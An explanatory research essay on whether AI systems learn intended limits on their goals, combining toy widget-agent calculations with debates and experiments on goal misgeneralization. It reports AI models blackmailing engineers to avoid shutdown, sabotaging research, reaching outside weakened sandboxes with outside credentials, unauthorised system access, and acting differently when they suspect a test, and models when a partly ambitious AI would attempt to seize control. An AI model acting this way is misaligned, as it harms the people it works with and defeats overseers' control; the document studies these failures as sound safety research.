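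In a controlled test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models almost always preferred the wrong response, rather than merely becoming uncertain.

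The researchers attribute this to the implicit models depending more on particular words. Raising the score of one response can lower the score of another that means the same thing in different words. On new subjects, such as code after training on general chat, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. As with b and 1/c, a choice that made no difference to the fit on the training data reversed the answer outside it. But the new responses differed in wording, not in the amount of anything, so the experiment does not show which kind of reward model would be more likely to learn a bound.

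### From fitted curves to goals

These results describe functions that networks fit to data, and an agent's goal may not take that form. A learned value function is the closest match. A planning agent might instead store a target of 20 and compare it with a running count. Where it stops would then depend on the stored number and on whether the comparison still works at larger scales. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed for graphs could handle much larger graphs than those in training if designers built the right non-linear operations into them. An agent with a built-in minimum operation could likewise represent a ceiling neatly, but as the example of b and 1/c shows, it would still need a source for the ceiling's value.

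A situation can be new to a language model even when the numbers in it are familiar. If a prompt mentions 5,000 widgets, the model has probably read that number many times, but it may be new that the factory is real, that the model controls the budget or that nobody is checking its work. No single quantity measures how far such a situation is from training, so there may be no line for the model to continue. Kang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar kinds of input are more relevant than results on larger numbers, but most of their experiments used images and none involved an agent pursuing a goal over many steps. A language model has also read a great deal about people who stop when they have enough and people who don't, which may influence its behaviour in a new situation more than the shape of any fitted curve.

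## Which bound simplicity and pretraining favour

Training episodes in which a system makes 10 widgets can't distinguish a bound of 20 from no bound, and no one in the debate over learned goals claims otherwise. Researchers disagree about which goal inductive bias then produces. Some expect capable systems to end up with very loose bounds or none, because they think such goals are simpler. Others point out that a model trained on human writing has already learned a good deal about what counts as enough.

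### Whether a goal without a bound is simpler

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that pushing on reality in some direction is "a simpler and more stable deep structure for planning" than pushing only up to a limit. A system that stops at a limit must also avoid building something else that pushes harder, and avoid going to extremes to push by exactly the right amount. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, not as a theorem. It is their main reason for predicting that training against excess would produce only a superficial fix.

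We can measure a goal's simplicity by writing it in a fixed language and counting the bits, with each extra bit halving the goal's prior probability. Suppose the language has eight operations, so choosing one takes 3 bits, and whole numbers are written in a standard code that uses 9 bits for 20 and 19 bits for 1,000. To add the intended bound to the widget goal, we replace x with min(x, 20), which takes 3 bits for the operation and 9 for the number. These 12 extra bits make "no bound" 2¹² = 4,096 times as probable as a bound of 20 under this prior.

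A bound of 1,000 takes 22 bits to specify, which makes it 1,024 times less probable than the intended bound. Loose bounds are more probable as a group, since the whole numbers above 20 together have 27 times the weight of 20 alone. Even so, "no bound" gets 98.7% of the probability in the compatible set, so simplicity in this sense favours it much more than a loose bound.

Widget training cannot change the odds between compatible bounds, so the initial advantage of 4,096 to 1 is permanent, and the choice of language matters a great deal. Suppose the agent's instructions contain an order for 20 widgets.

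| Language | Extra bits for the bound | Odds of "no bound" against the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the number 20 out in full | 12 | 4,096 to 1 |
| Can refer to the order size as one of four stored quantities | 5 | 32 to 1 |
| Has a term for "fill the order" as short as its term for "make widgets" | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Has a short term for "fill the order" and needs one more operation for "and keep going" | −3 | 1 to 8 |

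A well-known theorem states that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. That makes the choice of language unimportant when there is plenty of informative data. The choice still matters here, because a fixed number of bits is enough to change which bound is simpler.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a related objection in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that a short description makes a hypothesis likely only if the description language was chosen so that likely hypotheses have short descriptions, in which case "simple" just means "likely". To use simplicity as evidence, we would need to know which goals are simple for a neural network trained by gradient descent. As the network that stored its bound as b or as 1/b shows, this can depend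 heavily on details that nobody chose with the bound in mind.

Simplicity arguments also usually consider a goal in isolation, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, whereas a network's goal-directed behaviour involves many more of its parameters. A system that has learned thousands of tasks with clear end points probably already has some way to detect that a task is finished. A bound that reuses this mechanism might add very little complexity.

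### Whether a bound needs extra clauses

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that min(x, 20) leaves out most of what a bound needs. They imagine a lazy person who sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant. The widget agent can face the same choice. If it makes 20 widgets itself, that takes 0.2 in effort and it scores 20 − 0.2 = 19.8. Suppose it could instead build a helper that will make 5,000 widgets, with only 0.05 in effort. If only the agent's own effort counts against its score, building the helper scores 20 − 0.05 = 19.95. The agent therefore builds the helper, and the factory ends up with 5,000 widgets even though the agent's goal has exactly the intended bound.

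The agent would refuse if the penalty of 0.01 applied to every widget, whoever made it, because the helper would then be worth 20 − 0.05 − 50 = −30.05. This change adds no clause to the formula, which is still min(x, 20) − 0.01x, but changes what the penalty means. A bound can fail in the way they describe, but whether the remedy adds complexity depends again on what the system's concepts can easily express.

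Their claim about stability concerns what happens after training, when a system reflects on its goals, grows and perhaps modifies itself. Suppose the agent with B = 20 can make 5,000 widgets and can delete its own bound. If it deleted the bound, its future self would make 5,000 widgets, which scores 20 − 50 = −30 under its present goal. Keeping the bound scores 19.8, so the agent keeps it.

A goal of this kind is stable if exceeding the bound leaves the agent worse off, and can drift if it doesn't. But the calculation assumes that the agent has an explicit formula and applies it consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what happens to messier systems as developers push them to do much harder work, and a formula for widgets cannot test that prediction.

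### One insatiable preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, as described earlier, that a system with many goals is only as bounded as its least bounded goal. They call this argument a simplification of their point about deep structure. In *If Anyone Builds It* they add that a bounded goal can have the same effect as an unbounded one if the system is never certain that it has achieved the goal, or if it wants to defend the result forever.

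If a system's preferences add up, their sum has no ceiling when one term rises without limit and none of the others falls. Having more goals also makes it more likely that at least one is unbounded. If a system has 50 goals, and each independently has a 95% chance of being bounded, the chance that all 50 are bounded is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But if the goals are not independent, because one general habit of stopping when a task is done governs all of them, the chance could be close to 95%.

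The effort of getting more can stop an agent that is never satisfied. Suppose the value of y units of some good is ln(1 + y), which keeps rising but ever more slowly. If the effort of getting each unit subtracts 0.01 from that value, the agent stops at 99 units because another is not worth the effort. Better tools loosen this limit, as they do the bounds on effort described earlier. If they reduce the effort to 0.0001 per unit, the agent stops at 9,999 units.

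The route through uncertainty is weaker if checking works well. Suppose an agent has a task worth 20 to it, is 99% sure the task is done, and can halve its remaining doubt with each check. The first check is worth 0.1, the second 0.05, and each later one half as much as the one before. If making a check subtracts 0.01 from the value the agent gets, it makes 4 checks. If making a check subtracts a thousandth of that, it makes 14. As this burden falls, the number of checks grows much faster if each check is less informative, and a task of defending something forever has no natural end.

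The argument fails completely if the cap applies to the total. With a goal of min(widgets + gadgets, 20), an agent that has 20 widgets gains nothing from a gadget, even though gadgets have no cap of their own. Training would still have to produce the cap on the total, which, like any other bound, can't be detected below M. But training would have to get only one bound right instead of 50.

Satisfied preferences can also restrain unsatisfied ones when the agent has something to lose. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, such as a preference for a high score from a grader, as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control. It raises a concern about a system whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy in this way and 10% ambitious.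 Satisfying the 90% would leave the ambitious 10% to drive the system's behaviour, except that the system would still want to avoid getting caught and losing what it had been granted.

The strength of that restraint depends on how much the ambitious part could gain. Suppose the easily satisfied part has a weight of 0.9 and the ambitious part 0.1. Good behaviour gives the system 99% of what the first part wants and nothing of what the second wants, while a failed attempt to seize control gives it nothing. If success would fully satisfy both parts, good behaviour is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and success is worth 1, so the system makes the attempt only if its chance of success exceeds 89%. If the ambitious part has no bound and values success at 1,000 instead of 1, success is worth 100.9 and the threshold falls to 0.9%, although good behaviour leaves the system less than fully satisfied in both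 cases.

To measure satisfaction, Redwood Research's proposal has developers look for a payment that the system values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most. Developers can only offer what they can cheaply pay, and Redwood acknowledges that the procedure doesn't protect against ambitious wishes that the system keeps to itself. The proposal is not meant for systems vastly more powerful than humanity, which would still pose a high risk of taking control.

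### What the number of compatible goals shows

Infinitely many bounds are looser than the intended bound of 20, but that doesn't show that training will almost certainly miss it. If we spread the probability evenly over the whole numbers from 10 to 5,000, 99.8% of it falls on bounds looser than 20. If we spread it evenly over 1/B instead, where B is the bound, only half does. We can get a probability from a count only if we know which way of counting matches what training does.

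Belrose and Pope criticise this kind of reasoning by parodying an argument of Carlsmith's. Carlsmith argues that training may well produce schemers, systems that behave well in training to gain power later, because so many different goals would lead to scheming. Belrose and Pope reply that far more possible networks memorise their training data than generalise, so by the same logic nearly every network should fail on new examples.

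They give the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get nearly all the remaining sums wrong. Yet trained networks do well on sums they have not seen. Wider networks, which can express even more of these bad functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones.

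The bad solutions are also easy to reach. In another experiment they describe, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These networks had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds, but they scored below 53% on new images, compared with 98.5% for the ordinary network and 50% for guessing. Gradient descent doesn't pick at random from the solutions that fit the training data.

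This is a good reason not to derive a probability from the size of the compatible set, but a much weaker reason to expect a network to learn the intended bound. The unseen sums still had four-digit numbers, whereas the language models that Barman and colleagues tested failed on numbers longer than those in training. Addition also follows the same rule for all numbers, while the intended widget goal changes at 20, so a bias that helps a network learn addition could keep it from learning the bound.

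Belrose and Pope also mention that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. They count this against scheming, which requires a sudden change of behaviour. The same tendency could favour either a bounded or an unbounded goal. If the network computes a value, it could favour the bounded goal, whose value stops changing past 20. If the network chooses actions, it could favour the unbounded goal, because always making another widget requires no change of output, while stopping at 20 requires a sudden one.

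Yudkowsky holds that the world corrects capabilities differently from goals. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes him as writing that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, while the choice of a utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom". An agent that miscounts widgets will eventually notice, but it will observe nothing that shows 20 is enough. This explains why later experience might repair errors in arithmetic and not errors in goals. It does not explain the addition result, because the network also received no correction on the sums missing from its training.

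Carlsmith replies to Belrose and Pope that he never meant the count as a precise probability. In his analogy, a man named Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to think he may well have eaten Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, we know that he doesn't always choose the more common option, but we still know very little about what he eats.

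On this view, the fact that networks don't overfit should reassure us only if we can name the property that training prefers and show that safe goals have it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it. Until someone settles that problem, Carlsmith thinks our ignorance about inductive bias is a reason for concern. Applied to bounds, his position supports taking seriously the possibility that they are loose or absent, but it does not support the 99.8% figure.

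### What a language model brings from human text

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then train it to act as an assistant or agent. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models therefore understand concepts like helpfulness and honesty early on, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Evolution could not have shaped human motivations around genetic fitness in this way, because early humans had no concept of it.

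Human text is also full of filled orders, spent budgets, people refusing second helpings, and employees who leave decisions to their managers. A pretrained widget agent probably has short terms for all of these, which would put it near the bottom of the table of languages. It might learn to fill its order, a bound that would change with the order, whereas a network trained from scratch would have to learn the number 20. But as Carlsmith concedes, a system can understand a concept without caring about it. The same text also describes misers, conquerors and fictional machines that seize power.

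Some of the best evidence on how this prior affects behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. At the time, nearly all of their training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. The paper concludes that the models mostly fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

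The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it took the unethical option in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics and values | about 3% |
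| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens (pieces of text) | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though the AI in those conversations never faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

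In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on reasons changed behaviour in situations that the training did not contain, which is encouraging for the argument about bounds. In that sense, designers can adjust the prior. But Kutasov and colleagues measured whether a model would do something plainly wrong, not how much of something permissible it would take. A model with excellent ethics could refuse to blackmail anyone and still misjudge how many widgets to make, producing 5,000 when 20 were wanted.

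A later assessment, also from Anthropic, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test generalised badly, but Lindsey's is a reason not to treat their best result as typical.

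OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear once the model had also been trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The documents a model is trained on may therefore have little influence on how it acts after heavy later training, at least with this method.

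Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had better results. They let AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, each of these problems already had a public test that exposed it, and an unreached bound has no such test until someone builds a situation in which the system reaches it.

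Developers also control the prior less than their choice of data suggests. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced a tendency to blackmail in Google's Gemini largely to the model that wrote its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not. If a disposition to take too much spread in the same way, removing every example of excess from the data might not eliminate the disposition.

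### Restraint that does not depend on wanting less

Carlsmith doubts that an AI system has to want the right things to be safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI motivations may turn out strange, and accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that this depends most on the systems firmly refusing to take certain actions, such as seizing power. Image classifiers can be fooled in ways that people can't, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses. He hopes that refusals based on strange motivations could be reliable enough too.

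A widget agent with no bound might want 5,000 widgets and still refuse to steal the steel for them. That refusal would prevent overproduction whenever making more than 20 requires an act that the agent recognises as forbidden. It would not prevent overproduction if the steel is already in the warehouse and nobody has mentioned a limit. The refusal may also be untested, because the agent may never have had a chance to steal in training.

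Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with even some long-term ambition may look for the nearest plan its scruples allow, and that strange motivations make it harder to predict how those scruples will apply in a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such scruples in systems smarter than people. Recent incidents suggest that refusals are not yet dependable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several cases of unauthorised activity by Claude models, including access to real computer systems, partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A narrow task is a bounded goal, so giving a system bounded goals doesn't ensure that it will avoid harmful ways of achieving them.

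### What would change each side's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares already expect that training could make today's models act lazy, so more examples of modest behaviour would not change their view much. Their prediction is about what happens as systems become far more capable. It would lose support if a model kept the same stopping point while developers trained it to do much harder work, and if the helpers it built stopped there too. It would gain support if stopping points rose with capability even though no training episode had rewarded going further.

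Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to watch for such a rise. They think pretraining still strongly influences current models, but expect its influence to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. Any resulting shift in bounds beyond M would be a side effect of training on other things. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying this method to stopping points at successive stages of training could show whether the pretraining prior is fading and what is replacing it.

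Belrose and Pope disagree with Carlsmith about how far the good record of neural networks extends. Most of that record comes from tasks where the intended rule continues the pattern in the data. A more informative test would use tasks where the intended rule stops applying just beyond the data, so that continuing the pattern is the natural mistake. If networks usually stopped there, their bias would seem to favour what people intend, but if they usually continued, we could not take reassurance about bounds from their success at addition.

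Carlsmith bases part of his optimism on the kinds of failure seen so far. When he wrote, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for the sake of a strange long-term goal, though he said this could change quickly. One clear case would count against his optimism, as would evidence that safe behaviour carries over to new situations less well in more capable models.

The disagreement about alignment training is the easiest to test. Developers could train a model on conversations about when a person has enough money, help or authority, modelled on the advice that worked so well against blackmail. They could then give it a harmless job and far more capacity than it needs. If it stopped at a sensible point more often than a model without that training, it would have applied a general idea of "enough" to a limit that no training episode reached.

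## Experiments in which a limit matters only after training

Researchers have run small versions of this test since 2022. They train a system where some limit makes no difference to its behaviour, then move it somewhere the limit matters. Most of the 2022 experiments used small networks that learned simple games from scratch, so they provide little evidence about what current systems can do. But the games are simple enough that we can see exactly which limit had no effect during training and why.

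### Keys that open nothing

In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, described earlier, chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, and the agent kept collecting surplus keys when tests reversed the ratio. The game displays the keys an agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those while chests remained unopened. A habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains this better than a desire to own many keys, because the agent already owned the keys on display.

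Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, though they caution that other goals might also explain the behaviour. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests, and because picking up keys was correlated with reward in the training mazes.

A few surplus keys in training might not have corrected the habit quickly. The training method discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a chest opened 100 steps late was still worth 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90% of its full value. The penalty for a detour to collect extra keys was therefore small unless it made the agent run out of time. Average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but that gap doesn't measure the harm done by surplus keys, because the maximum reward also depends on how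 many chests the agent can open.

Keys are useful only for opening chests, so the experiment shows an agent pursuing a means beyond the point where it helps. This makes it a reasonable model for the pursuit of money or influence. It is less informative about a limit on something the designers want for its own sake, such as widgets. Other researchers reused the game in 2025 to study which mazes to train on.

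### Trees that grow back, and trees that do not

The tree-chopping game of Shah and colleagues is the closest match to the argument about bounds, because there the agent's own lack of skill kept the limit slack. The game starts with 10 trees on a 10 × 10 grid, and each tree the agent chops earns 1. When n trees are left, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

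A new tree appears on average about every 3.5 steps when nine trees are standing, about every 12 steps when one is standing, and every million steps when none are. Reducing the forest from nine trees to one makes regrowth about three times slower, while chopping the last tree almost ends it. The most important limit for the agent to learn is to leave at least one tree.

The researchers ran 256 copies of the game at once, with no resets and no separate test phase. They measured the agent's *affinity* for trees, which is about 0 if it chops no more than an agent moving at random and about 1 if it chops as greedily as possible. They marked four points in the run.

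| Point | State of the forests | Affinity for trees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Usually 10 trees | Close to random, so the agent rarely chops |
| B | The agent is clearing most copies completely | Well above zero, even with 1 to 3 trees left |
| C | Trees begin to recover | Near zero with 1 to 3 trees left |
| D | Usually 6 to 9 trees | Near zero with 1 to 6 trees left, rising sharply from 7 |

The agent's reward reached its first peak just before point B. An observer watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement up to the collapse. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run, but saw the same pattern in the others.

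The agent recovered because it could still get some evidence in favour of restraint. A new tree takes a million steps on average to appear in a cleared copy, but the agent learned from all 256 copies together. If all of them were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. If the agent left that tree standing, another would follow within about 12 steps on average.

In the variant where trees cannot grow back once they are all gone, the agent never recovered. After the last tree was gone, no action could earn a reward, so the agent had nothing more to learn from. Continued learning corrected the first agent only because its mistake was reversible.

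The method used to measure affinity could also help researchers notice a missing limit earlier. The researchers ran the policy in separate 200-step episodes and kept the number of trees fixed by adding a new one as soon as the agent chopped one. A test like this can show how an agent behaves with only three trees before its own chopping has ever made trees scarce. The test is only approximate, because the trees that survive in a real run tend to be farther from the agent than randomly placed ones.

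The experiment differs from the widget example because the tree agent's failure may have come from a mistaken belief about regrowth rather than a goal without a bound. The agent had little experience of thin forests, and even an agent that wanted as much wood as possible over the long run would chop sustainably if it understood how trees grow back. Overchopping also reduced the agent's reward, which eventually corrected its behavior, but a system that exceeds an intended bound on money or influence may lose nothing by doing so unless its designers have made the reward fall beyond that point.

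### Shields after the monsters are gone

The same researchers' monster game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 × 14 grid. Each shield destroys only one monster, so an agent never needs more shields than there are monsters left, but it can carry up to ten.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They dropped the best and worst run for each length and tested the remaining eight agents on 200-step episodes. Every run lasted at least three billion steps, by which time performance had stopped improving, so the agents trained on short episodes were not undertrained.

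The agents described earlier kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The researchers place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum that runs from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present, so the agents had learned part of the limit. However, these results are averages over eight agents. A middling average could mean that all eight mildly preferred shields or that a few strongly preferred them. The difference would matter to a designer who trains only one agent.

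The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, as we would expect of agents that no longer cared about shields. They did so without having experienced steps 101 to 200 in training, because their episodes only had to be long enough to include some time without monsters.

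### Questions with nothing left to ask

Shah and colleagues also found a related failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples instead of training it on the task. In each example, a computer evaluated an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and asked for both values before it answered. The researchers then gave the model new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

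Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it tended to ask a question even when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user had told it the value of 6. The prompt had stated that the computer provides the answer when it knows the values of all the variables.

Three rules fit the ten examples:

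- Ask until nothing is unknown.
- Ask exactly twice.
- Ask until nothing is unknown, but always ask at least once.

Gopher succeeded with one and three unknowns, so it was not following the rule "ask exactly twice". Its failure with none suggests that it was following the rule with a minimum of one question. Every example had two unknowns, so that minimum never affected the number of questions. Gopher had learned when to stop asking, but it had also learned a lower limit that nobody intended. An unintended limit is the opposite of a missing one, but it arises in the same way. The experiment is weaker evidence about training because it never changed the model's parameters, and because Gopher is far less capable than the models of 2026.

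The researchers designed the tree, monster and Gopher examples to show the fault, but they also report a case they did not design. An agent from another project had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, so following the partner was always safe. The researchers then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent had not learned a limit on how long to trust a partner, so it kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own negative rewards.

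### Exceeding a limit that is already in force

The agent that followed the bad guide could see its losses, and Gopher had an instruction telling it when to answer. Missing evidence in training may therefore only partly explain why systems go too far. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested language models in simulations where the limit applies from the start and the model sees a penalty whenever it exceeds that limit. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each in every simulation, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the full history of its actions and rewards.

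In the simplest of these simulations, the model decides how much to eat to keep an internal level near a target. The level also changes randomly by −5 to +3 each step. Each unit eaten earns 1, but if the level is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses 10 times the distance. Eating 5 units and ending 11 above the target therefore earns 5 and loses 110. Both models mostly kept the level close to the target, so they could follow a bound when there was only one.

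Another version has two levels with independent targets and the same rules. Some runs there went badly wrong, including these three by GPT-4o mini:

| Run | Early behaviour | Second level at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | Close to both targets at first | 131 above target |
| Trial 4 | Close to both targets for about 40 steps | 227 above target |
| Trial 6 | Close to both targets for about 8 steps | 10,978 above target |

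In trial 6, the model was already 24 above the target at step 10 and received a penalty of 240. At step 98 it ate 320 units, which earned it 320 and lost it 106,570. The limit was binding throughout this stretch, and the history the model could see contained dozens of penalties for exceeding it.

The same run also gives a reason to doubt that the model had a goal of consuming more. From step 31, the amounts it consumed for the second target were 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and near the end they were 310, 315, 320 and 325. A model could produce these numbers by continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list such self-imitation among their possible explanations. They also suggest that models may default to maximising when they are uncertain, and that long repetitive tasks may shift a model's internal state. Another possibility they raise is that training may add rewards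 together, which can make it worthwhile to neglect one objective. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. If self-imitation is the main cause, a model can consume far more than a limit allows without having any goal that favours doing so.

A third simulation has no target. The model divides up to 10 units per step between two totals, and each added unit brings less reward as its total grows. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total for the last 90 steps and finished with 1,076 in the first and 154 in the second. By then, putting 10 more units into the first total added about 0.9 to its reward, while putting them into the second would have added about 6.3. It was also losing 460 per step to a penalty for imbalance. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

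The models sometimes took too little rather than too much. In a fourth simulation, they harvested a resource that grows back faster when more of it remains, much like the trees. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest more than was good for long-run yields. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvest too little. In one run it repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 units, although under the growth formula it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing a full stock.

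These results show that excess can have causes other than an unreached limit. A model may respect a limit for 40 steps and then abandon it, so a short test can miss the problem even if the model reaches the limit. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by reading logs, and they published selected runs without overall rates, so readers cannot tell from the paper how common the failures were. The models are also old. Each run consists of 100 short answers, so it would be easy to repeat the runs on 2026 models and see whether the problem persists after two years of progress.

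### Current models in a leaky sandbox

Current models often work inside sandboxes, which can hide a learned limit just as the end of a short episode can. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests its Claude models by giving them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placing something outside that would help with the task. Recent models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

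Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. If the sandbox had been intact, all three models would have scored zero, and the result would not have shown which of them would respect the boundary without a barrier.

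O'Rahilly and Kaviani also report that simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. They recommend, among other things, describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. If a description is enough to keep a model inside, the model probably lacked knowledge of where the boundary was, rather than the willingness to respect it. This result is more hopeful than those for Gopher and the BioBlue models, which failed despite having instructions.

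These tests measure whether a model stays within its permissions, not how much it would take if it had permission. The cause of the drop from 39% to about 3% is also unclear. Later models may have trained on similar situations, or they may have learned a restraint that would carry over to other boundaries.

Models may also recognise the test. In a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The size and direction of the effect are unclear, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of either. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate in real use could be higher than 3.1%.

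### How often limits go missing

The learned limit was missing for keys, partial for shields and intact for Gopher's decision about when to stop asking. Good results in training did not predict which outcome to expect. The tree agent was getting more reward than ever just before it cleared its forests, and the agents trained on 25-step episodes had stopped improving at their task before they failed on longer episodes.

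The experiments cannot be used to estimate how often training produces each outcome, because the researchers chose many of the games to make failure likely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a more systematic approach. Researchers could take the features of a training environment that never change, such as the ratio of keys to chests, and vary them one at a time after training. They could then count how many of the changes lead to goal misgeneralization, and repeat the count for larger models. If some of those features were limits that were never reached during training, the count would also help estimate how often a network learns such limits anyway.

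## Training situations that make the bound bind

Training can correct a loose bound only when the system can sometimes exceed the intended bound and the reward gives no credit for anything beyond it. Suppose the widget agent's designers raise its capacity from 10 to 100 widgets and compare two rewards. One gives credit for every widget, and the other gives credit for only the first 20. Both subtract 0.01 per widget for effort.

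| Capacity in training | Widgets the reward pays for | Score with B = 20 | Score with B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | First 20 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | All | 19.8 | 99 |
| 100 | First 20 | 19.8 | 19 |

In the last row, the agent with the loose bound and an agent with no bound each make 80 surplus widgets and lose 0.8 in reward for the wasted effort. In the third row, the agent with the intended bound falls 79.2 short of the best score, so training selects against it. Raising the capacity without capping the reward is therefore worse than leaving the capacity at 10.

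### How strong the signal is

A loss of 0.8 out of 19.8 is small and comes entirely from the effort penalty. Its small size matters in a method like GRPO, described earlier, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose four attempts produce 15, 20, 60 and 100 widgets, and the designers are considering an extra penalty of 1 for each widget past 20.

| Widgets | Reward with the cap | Advantage | Reward with the cap and the charge | Advantage |
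|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.85 | −3.41 | 14.85 | +26.59 |
| 20 | 19.80 | +1.54 | 19.80 | +31.54 |
| 60 | 19.40 | +1.14 | −20.60 | −8.86 |
| 100 | 19.00 | +0.74 | −61.00 | −49.26 |

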